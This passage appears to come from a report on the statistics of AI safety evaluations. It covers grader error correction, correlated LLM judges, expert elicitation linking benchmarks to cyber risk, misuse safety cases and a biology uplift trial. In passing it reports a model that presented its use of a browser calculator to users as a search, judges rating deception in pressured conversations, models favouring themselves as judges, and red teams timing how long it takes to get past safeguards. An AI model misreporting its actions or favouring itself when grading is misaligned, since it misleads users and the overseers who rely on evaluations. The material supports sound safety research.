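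Correlations this high do occur, at least in tests of ability. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same school mathematics problem. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. But programming tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, so an evaluator has to measure the correlation and cannot infer it from a shared source.

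*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions that share a rule have a correlation near 0.9, so its thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the three leading models, which scored within a point of one another, are no longer distinguishable.

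If nobody has labelled the families, an evaluator can try to infer them from the similarity of the prompts, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does. The same limit applies to repeated measurements of one item, which are worth at most 1 ÷ ρ independent measurements, however many there are. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an answer by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

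Counting results by prompt can also hide the share of answers that are harmful, which matters because users receive answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. None of the nine public disclosures by AI developers that Kaur reviewed reported how strongly the results were correlated.

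### Which assumptions matter most

Correlation within families multiplies the number of prompts needed by at most the size of a family, and an evaluator can avoid the problem by writing more varied prompts. Assuming two fixed harm rates can cause a much larger error. Suppose a dangerous system is equally likely to misbehave once in 100, once in 1,000 or once in 10,000 trials, and an acceptable one never does. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then the average of the probabilities of passing at the three rates. After 915 clean trials it is 0.44, whereas it would be 0.0001 if every dangerous system misbehaved once in 100. The clean run almost rules out a system that misbehaves once in 100 trials, but it is only weak evidence against the two lower rates.

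Rare harms still matter, because a harm that occurs once in a million queries will appear about once a day in a service that answers a million queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An evaluator who takes 20 answers per prompt can still miss harmful answers by recording only the majority verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer matched the majority of 20 for 92.5% of prompts, but a prompt that gets nine harmful answers out of 20 can still count as safe under a majority verdict.

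Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to measure rare harm. They altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers often, and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Kaur's floors therefore apply only to ordinary sampling, but an outside evaluator who has no access to the model's internals can't use this method to get below them.

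It also helps to record a probability for each prompt instead of a yes or no. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000 prompts, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution.

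That assumption matters most because more trials cannot correct for its failure. If users send kinds of prompts that the test lacks, a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate in use. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test's prompts are so unlike the dangerous ones that any system would pass. If an unacceptable system has a harm rate of 0.01 and an acceptable one 0.005, the likelihood ratio of a clean result falls to 0.36 after about 340 trials and then rises again. After 915 trials it is 0.84, whereas it would be 0.01 without that 5% chance. Even an acceptable system would probably have failed at least once by then, so a perfect record increasingly suggests that the test cannot detect harm.

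Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, proved a more pessimistic version of this result and illustrated it with the protection software of a nuclear power plant. They allowed for a small probability, such as 5%, that test outcomes are positively correlated. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, a thousand clean tests provide no more evidence than one. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, confidence in the software rises to a peak as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero.

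The gap between AI safety prompts and real use can be partly measured. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries come from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the forecasts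 did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The largest error for that model was a 21-fold underestimate. The researchers predicted that the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and later found that it did so in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so realistic prompts alone are not enough. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer harms, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and red-teaming, and a clean result from these is hard to interpret without q₁ and q₀.

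## Measuring and correcting a grader's errors

Simulated conversations and red-team attacks produce many answers, and a grader has to mark each one before anyone can count the harmful ones. The grader is often a language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read everything. It misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones, so the share of answers it flags usually differs from the share that are harmful.

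A grader has its own sensitivity (how often it flags a harmful answer) and specificity (how often it passes a harmless one). These are rates for single answers, so they differ from the 0.8 and 0.9 in the running example, which describe how well a whole test sorts dangerous systems from safe ones.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are truly harmful. Some of the grader's flags fall on those answers and the rest are false alarms:

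flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive case, but the algebra is the same.

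Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 flags 350 of a system's 1,000 answers as harmful. The corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.35 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.214. At that rate, the grader would correctly flag about 193 of 214 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 157 of 786 harmless ones, which adds up to the 350 flags and means that nearly half of them are false alarms.

This grader overstates the harm rate of any system whose true rate is below two-thirds and understates it above that. It also makes systems look more alike than they are. If retraining lowers a system's true harm rate by ten points, the flag rate falls by only seven.

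The correction can also give a negative harm rate. For this grader, a flag rate of 0.15 would imply −0.07. This may be due to chance in a small sample, in which case the estimate should be zero, but it may also mean that the assumed specificity is too low.

### Why a weak grader magnifies small errors

The correction divides by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it also divides any error in the flag rate by J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. With J = 0.7, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimated harm rate by 1.4 points. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, J is 0.2 and the same error moves the estimate by five points. A flag rate of 0.45 then implies a harm rate of 0.25, and a flag rate of 0.46 implies 0.30.

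Values of J this low do occur. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated J at between 0.14 and 0.46 for two OpenAI models predicting which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* had a J of 0.09 on one benchmark, so an error of one percentage point in its acceptance rate would move the corrected estimate by 11 points. That model accepted 79% of wrong answers. Asking it several times and taking the majority verdict would make this worse, because a majority vote helps only when the grader is right more than half the time on both correct and incorrect answers.

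When harms are rare, even a good grader's flags can be mostly false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the grader has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.99, it flags about 1.1% of answers, and more than nine in ten of those flags are false alarms. Correcting for them requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. To estimate the harm rate with a standard error of 0.0005, an evaluator would need to measure specificity on about 50,000 answers already known to be harmless.

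Having a person check every flagged answer takes much less work. It removes the false alarms if the person judges correctly, but it does not find the harmful answers that the grader missed. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the 520 clean trials discussed earlier provide about as much evidence as 468 clean trials with a grader that misses nothing, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to 0.64%.

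### Uncertainty from the calibration set

Nobody knows a grader's error rates exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, in which people have marked the same answers as the grader. If that set contains m₁ harmful answers and m₀ harmless ones, and the grader alone has marked n others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

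The first term is the sampling error in the flag rate. The other two come from not knowing the specificity and sensitivity exactly. Lee and colleagues use this formula, adjusted slightly for small samples, to build a confidence interval.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the same system, in addition to the 1,000 that only the grader marks. About 43 will be harmful and 157 harmless. The 95% interval for the harm rate is then 0.13 to 0.30. An interval that ignores the grader's errors is 0.32 to 0.38, which is much narrower and does not contain the true rate.

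Having the language model mark a million answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error only from 8.6 points to 7.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, and mainly from the specificity. Most of the system's answers are harmless, so the evaluator needs to know how the grader treats harmless answers. A calibration set with 100 answers of each kind would widen the margin to 9.9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

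They tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration answers and a grader slightly worse than this one. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the raw rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out.

### Prediction-powered inference

The 200 human labels contain information that the Rogan–Gladen correction does not use. If people chose those answers at random, the share they marked harmful is itself an estimate of the harm rate. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from that share and uses the grader only to adjust it:

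estimate = harmful share in the labelled set + λ × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the labelled set)

Suppose the grader flags 38% of the labelled answers but 35% of the large set. The labelled answers were then probably slightly worse than average by chance, so the estimate should come down a little, by an amount that depends on the number λ. The plain version of the method sets λ to 1. A tuned version, PPI++, picks the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, which is about 0.43 in this example. If the grader's flags were uncorrelated with the human labels, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by zero.

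The formulas in Chen and colleagues give these margins for the example:

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.6 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 6.3 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 5.7 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 4.8 |

Here, counting the harmful answers among the 200 human-labelled ones would have given a better estimate than applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the grader's results. Even a tuned method narrows the margin of error by only about a point compared with using the human labels alone.

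Chen and colleagues prove that the plain method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect, and that no standard method beats the tuned version when answers are either right or wrong. The differences were larger on their human-preference data, where the graders were weak and each calibration set had fewer than 50 labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, while the tuned intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

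Lee and colleagues also worked out when correcting a grader is better than using the same labels for a direct count. For correction to be better, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must score at least 0.85 on both, even when half of all answers are harmful. At a harm rate of 5%, both must be at least about 0.96. None of the seven language models they tested as graders met the condition on human preferences between chatbots, although one did on an easier benchmark.

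The Rogan–Gladen correction is still the right choice when the calibration set comes from a different source than the answers being evaluated. Evaluators often include many harmful answers in such a set to study the grader's mistakes. If half the answers in the set are harmful, plain prediction-powered inference estimates the harm rate in the example at 0.30, because the grader's average error is different in that mix. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.21. Error rates have the same advantage over a table of P(state given result). This advantage depends on the grader having the same error rates on both sets of answers, which can fail when a developer reuses one calibration across systems.

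### How far the choice of grader moves a result

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much a safety score depends on the grading method. They recorded 120 conversations in which a simulated user pressured GPT-5.5, and had language models judge whether GPT-5.5 had deceived the user. Claude Opus 4.7 rated GPT-5.5's behaviour acceptable in 80% of the conversations, while Grok 4.3 rated it acceptable in 95% of the same conversations.

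Random variation does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.5's scores stayed between 81% and 83% when it judged the conversations five more times. But two graders can give similar overall scores and still disagree about individual conversations. GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's overall scores were only two points apart, yet of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only ten.

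The choice of judge also changed which system looked best. With GPT-5.5 as judge, Opus 4.7 scored 64% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. With Opus 4.7 as judge, Opus 4.7 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 80%. Each model scored higher when it was the judge, though three judges are too few to show that favouritism was the cause.

The score also depended on the judge's instructions. It was about 80% when Fogliato and colleagues told the GPT-5.5 judge to flag anything plausible, and above 90% when they told it to flag only unambiguous evidence. The rule for combining marks can also affect the score. In this test, a conversation failed if it broke any one of up to ten criteria. If a judge wrongly marks each criterion as broken 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will fail about 18% of faultless conversations that are graded on ten criteria. Adding criteria can therefore make a system look worse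 even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

A similar test of whether the system infers sensitive facts about people was less fragile. No change of judge or scoring rule moved its overall score by more than about six points. But the study's confidence intervals leave out judge error, as Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator who reports such an interval with a single judge's score will often overstate how much the test has shown.

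The study had no true labels, so these results can't show which judge was right. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as deception. Human labels fix a definition, but people make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader's error rates, when measured against human labels, describe its agreement with the human annotator.

Suppose the annotator in the earlier example has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The grader's sensitivity will appear to be 0.79 instead of 0.9. The corrected harm rate will be 0.24 instead of 0.21, because it will measure the share of answers the annotator would have marked harmful. An evaluator who knows the annotator's error rates can correct for them in the same way, but only if the annotator and the grader make their mistakes independently.

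### Estimating errors without true labels

When true labels are too expensive to obtain, *latent-class methods* try to estimate the harm rate and the graders' error rates together, using only the pattern of agreement among several graders. The main assumption is that the graders' errors are independent of each other given the true label. Graders then agree more often than chance only because their labels all depend on the true one, so strong agreement is evidence that they are accurate.

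Two graders' marks on a single group of answers are not enough to estimate the graders' error rates. The four possible combinations of marks give three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates for each grader. Hui and Walter (1980) solved this by using two groups of answers with different harm rates, which gives six frequencies and six unknowns as long as each grader has the same error rates in both groups. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the idea by grouping cases by a model's score.

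With three graders, one group is enough, because there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method handles this case and larger panels. But the data fit equally well if "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped throughout, so the analyst must also assume that the graders are mostly better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the labelling that agrees better with the majority vote.

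These methods fail when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly uses three copies of the grader from the earlier example. All three flag the same 35% of answers, so the data fit a model in which every grader is perfect and the harm rate is 0.35, although the true rate is 0.21.

Real panels are less extreme, but their errors still overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They made ten judges by prompting each of five small models in two styles. The ten had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would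 have been, and the panel was worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three models from Google.

On a set of answers about safety, the same three models were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If the two possible labels are equally common, three such judges agree as often as three independent judges that are right 91% of the time. An evaluator who applied the Dawid–Skene method to their verdicts would therefore conclude that they were about 91% accurate.

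One explanation for judges' correlated errors is that models learn from overlapping data and receive similar prompts. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) makes this argument and proposes a statistical model that includes the dependence between judges. But better ways of combining votes may not be enough. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), standard methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap caused by correlated errors, even with access to the true labels. Hossain and colleagues had more success by varying the panel. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, because the two groups made different mistakes.

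Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the evaluator assumes nothing about how the graders' errors are related, agreement alone cannot rule out any harm rate from 0 to 1, however many models the evaluator consults. This holds even if the evaluator assumes that harmful answers attract at least as many flags as harmless ones.

Minimum values for a grader's sensitivity and specificity are enough to put useful limits on the harm rate. If sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity is at least *b*, the harm rate lies between (flag rate + *b* − 1) ÷ *b* and flag rate ÷ *a*. With minimums of 0.9 and 0.8 and a flag rate of 0.35, the range is 0.19 to 0.39. These limits hold however the graders' errors are related, but the minimums have to come from a human-labelled sample. A small random sample is usually more useful than adding graders.

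### Using the corrected rate in the decision

The corrected harm rate must enter the decision model as a probability distribution. Suppose the developer considers a system dangerous if more than 25% of its answers in this test are harmful. The estimate of 21% is below that limit, so a developer who uses only the estimate will treat the system as safe and release it.

With the Rogan–Gladen margin of 8.6 points, there is about a 21% chance that the true rate is above the limit. This assumes that every harm rate was equally likely before seeing the data; a developer with a more informative prior should combine it with the data. At the running example's losses, releasing the system has an expected loss of 21 and holding it has an expected loss of 7.9, so the developer should hold it. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives the same estimate but lowers that chance to 7%. The expected loss is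 then 7.0 for releasing and 9.3 for holding, so the developer should release the system.

An analyst can also build the distribution by simulation. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) does this with a Bayesian model that first treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each grader's sensitivity and specificity, then updates on the labelled answers. In the present example, if the grader passed 126 of the 157 harmless answers and flagged 39 of the 43 harmful ones, the analyst would use those counts to draw thousands of plausible pairs of error rates. Each pair gives a harm rate, and each action's expected loss is its average loss over all the draws. If the model also uses the 43 harmful answers out of 200 as evidence about the harm rate, the spread of harm rates is close to that of the tuned method.

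Neither calculation accounts for an unrepresentative calibration set. If the grader's specificity on this system's answers is 0.85 rather than 0.8, a flag rate of 0.35 implies a harm rate of 0.27, which is above the limit.

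## Linking a benchmark score to the risk that matters

Correcting a grader's errors improves the estimate of how a system performs on a benchmark. But a benchmark measures a skill, such as solving security puzzles or answering questions about viruses, while the release decision depends on harm. Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, the other abilities needed for an attack, and defences that fail. The decision model therefore needs a node for the skill between the hidden state and the score.

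Most safety benchmarks leave readers to work out how a score relates to the risk that matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. The review also points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

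### How a skill node dilutes the evidence

Suppose a benchmark detects a skill with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19 for the skill. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous systems have the skill, but so do 30% of safe ones, perhaps because they lack something else an attacker would need. A system can test positive because it has the skill and the benchmark detects it, or because it lacks the skill and the benchmark gives a false alarm:

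P(positive given dangerous) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

P(positive given safe) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

The likelihood ratio for danger is 0.86 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.7. A clean result is also weaker evidence about danger than about the skill. It divides the odds that the system has the skill by 19, but the odds that it is dangerous by only 4.9.

Youden's J gives a quick way to see the loss. The benchmark's J for the skill is 0.9, and the skill's J as a sign of danger is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Their product, 0.54, is the benchmark's J for danger. This multiplication works whenever the score depends on danger only through the skill.

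Even a benchmark that measured the skill perfectly would not remove the dilution. A positive result would multiply the odds of danger by only 3, and a clean one would divide them by 7. The same limits apply to any number of benchmarks that measure the same skill. With the running example's prior and losses, the benchmark is worth 4.7 and a perfect measure of the skill 5.3, whereas a test that detected danger directly with error rates of 0.05 would be worth 8.05. If the release loss is 1,000, a clean result must divide the odds of danger by about 11 to change the decision, so even the perfect measure of the skill is worth nothing.

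The link also weakens as systems improve. If 99% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones have the skill, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. A benchmark that nearly every new system passes therefore does little to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

An analyst can also express the link as the probability of danger given the skill, instead of the probability of the skill given danger. Out of 1,000 systems with these figures, 360 have the skill and 90 of those are dangerous, so the probability of danger given the skill is 0.25. Among the 640 without the skill, the probability of danger is 0.016. Experts may find probabilities in this direction easier to judge, because they depend on what an attacker could do with a given skill.

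### Asking experts what a score means

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts this kind of question. They used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in which the solver must break through a computer system's defences to find a hidden string. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a natural measure of its difficulty.

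In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and then steals data or money. The experts estimated the probability of only one step, that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware once the phishing has worked. Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25% for a group without AI help. For each of five puzzles, the experts estimated the probability for a group with a language model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

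Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The researchers excluded two more who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts worked online in two groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. They made an individual estimate, discussed it within the group and then revised it. Their final estimates, in per cent, were:

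| Hardest puzzle solved (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28, 28, 28, 29 | 25.5, 25.5, 30 |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 35, 41, 45, 45 | 27, 28, 28 |
| Unbreakable (123 minutes) | 32, 40, 45 | 30, 30 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) | 55, 60, 60 | 33, 33 |
| Frog WAF (330 minutes) | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

The groups nearly agreed about weak models but disagreed widely about strong ones. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average estimate for the hardest puzzle is 58%, but none of the five experts gave that figure.

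The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because members had seen one another's estimates and arguments. One expert in Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to ask whether a puzzle resembled a real network instead of whether it was hard. The five answers may therefore provide little more evidence than two independent opinions. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

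Murray and colleagues conclude that writing more such puzzles would not help, which is consistent with the limit on what any measure of a single skill can show. They call the difference between a test result and what it means in the real world the *inference gap*, and recommend tests that more closely resemble the harmful activity. Their experts also took the AI model's skill as given, so a full decision model would still have to include the benchmark's errors in measuring that skill.

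### From one step to a whole attack

Decision-makers need to estimate the total harm from an attack, and an attack has many steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the workshop's approach to whole attacks. Its six-step method uses a *Bayesian network*, which is an influence diagram without the decision and payoff nodes.

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The lists in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps the most important ones, judging by history, plausibility or new AI abilities. The analyst then specifies the structure of each scenario, which consists of the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps that must succeed and the damage from a success. The analyst splits a step only until an expert could estimate each part, because very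 fine divisions leave out routes that an expert would have considered implicitly.

The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, mainly from past incidents. To check whether expert review would catch mistakes, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. The test was small, with only one reviewer, but it suggests that an expert's approval of such figures carries some information.

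In the fourth step, the analyst picks a benchmark for each part of the scenario that AI could affect, and ranks its tasks by difficulty. In the fifth step, the elicitation, experts consider about five levels of ability. For each level, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

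Finally, the analyst combines the estimates. If an attack requires all of several steps, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from one, which assumes that the routes fail independently.

As an invented example, suppose ten criminal groups each make four attempts a year. A group can get in by phishing, with probability 0.4, or through a software flaw, with probability 0.2, so it gets in with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Its malware then works with probability 0.25, and it reaches its goal with probability 0.5. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.52 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.065. The 40 attempts a year would then produce 2.6 successes on average, and at $5 million each the expected damage is $13 million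 a year.

Under Group B's estimate for the malware step, a system that could solve the hardest puzzle adds $6.8 million of harm, bringing the damage to about $20 million. Under Group A's estimate, it adds $24.3 million, bringing the damage to about $37 million. Every other number is the same in both calculations.

In practice each input is a range, so the analyst simulates the damage over thousands of draws, as with a grader's error rates. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a draw from one expert, because mixing experts' figures could produce a combination that none of them believes. The simulation gives a distribution of yearly damage and shows which disagreement between experts affects it most.

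### A language model in the expert's place

Because experts are scarce, the researchers also tried a language model as the estimator. They first had the model analyse what a system that solved a given puzzle would be able to do. They then had it estimate the probability in the role of five different security specialists, and averaged the five answers. The model's estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzles and changed sensibly when the researchers made the attackers stronger or the defences better. Its figures and reasons closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

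When the researchers compared expected harm on the same scenario, the language model rated a system that had mastered Cybench as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did, so its estimates of added risk were lower. The reason it gave, like Group B's, was that Cybench contains only puzzles. With a different benchmark of similar abilities, its estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points.

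None of these checks shows that the language model is right. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and five roles played by one model will share many of its errors, as graders built on the same model do. A developer who replaced the human experts with this estimator would get a lower risk estimate because of one contested argument about puzzles.

The researchers' network leaves out some dependences, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they probably understate the risk where a few events cause most of the damage. One benchmark also informs many estimates, so a single error can affect them all. If evaluators fail to draw out a system's full ability, and the estimate for each step of a three-step attack is 20% too low as a result, the estimated probability of success will be about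 half what it should be. Murray and colleagues expect the possibility of such a failure to outweigh every other input once a network includes it.

### Counting the attacker's time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects a test to harm through the time an attacker has to spend. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In this example, the system can already give dangerous help, so the case depends on whether safeguards, such as training the system to refuse and banning suspicious accounts, make that help too slow to get.

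The model has one basic equation:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time spent trying, both without the AI system and with an unprotected version of it. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to persist. The remaining input comes from a test in which a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the evaluator records how much time each member spends getting past the safeguards. That time shifts the success curve for the unprotected system later. If an attacker could reach a 2% chance of success after four weeks with the unprotected system, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes eight more weeks, the attacker reaches 2% only after twelve weeks.

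Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, half of whom give up after four weeks and half after twelve. Without AI, the four-week group never succeeds and the twelve-week group succeeds 1% of the time, which gives 0.5 successes a year. With the unprotected system, they succeed 2% and 6% of the time, for a total of 4. With safeguards, the twelve-week group succeeds 2% of the time and the four-week group gets too little help to succeed, for a total of 1. The safeguards therefore reduce the *uplift*, the risk that the system adds, from 3.5 successes a year to 0.5.

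A developer can compare that number with a limit, which is difficult with only a count of successful red-team attacks. The developer can also use the model to estimate how quickly it must react. Clymer and colleagues simulated the discovery of a method that defeats the safeguards for every request. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer who could respond within one month would be in time.

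Most of the inputs are still expert guesses. For instance, the model fixes the number of attempts, so it leaves out people who would try only because AI had made success more likely. The researchers call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that such a model is generally more helpful than none. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but the researchers warn that too much caution will produce false alarms.

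### Measuring the link in a laboratory

The most uncertain inputs to these models are the chances of success with and without AI, and an experiment can measure both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet with leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had no safety classifiers to block answers.

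The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both figures were too high, which is a reason for caution about elicited numbers in general. But the trial is fairly weak evidence against the predicted ratio of 2.25. If the baseline success rate is set to its best-fitting value in each case, the trial's result is about 3.4 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it multiplied the success rate by 2.25. A single clean result in the running example is stronger evidence. So few people finished that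 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures point towards a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. From it, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

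These models had scored well on biology benchmarks, and the researchers suggest several reasons why they helped participants so little in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models gave participants useful instructions for growing cells but often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Using AI more did not predict success in growing cells.

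The trial has an inference gap too. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks, so the results don't show whether a novice could manage the whole process. The models tested date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A trial takes months and covers only the models available at the time, while a benchmark can test a new model within days. A developer will usually need benchmarks for speed and an occasional trial to check what the benchmark scores mean.

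### Uneven ability and the wrong average

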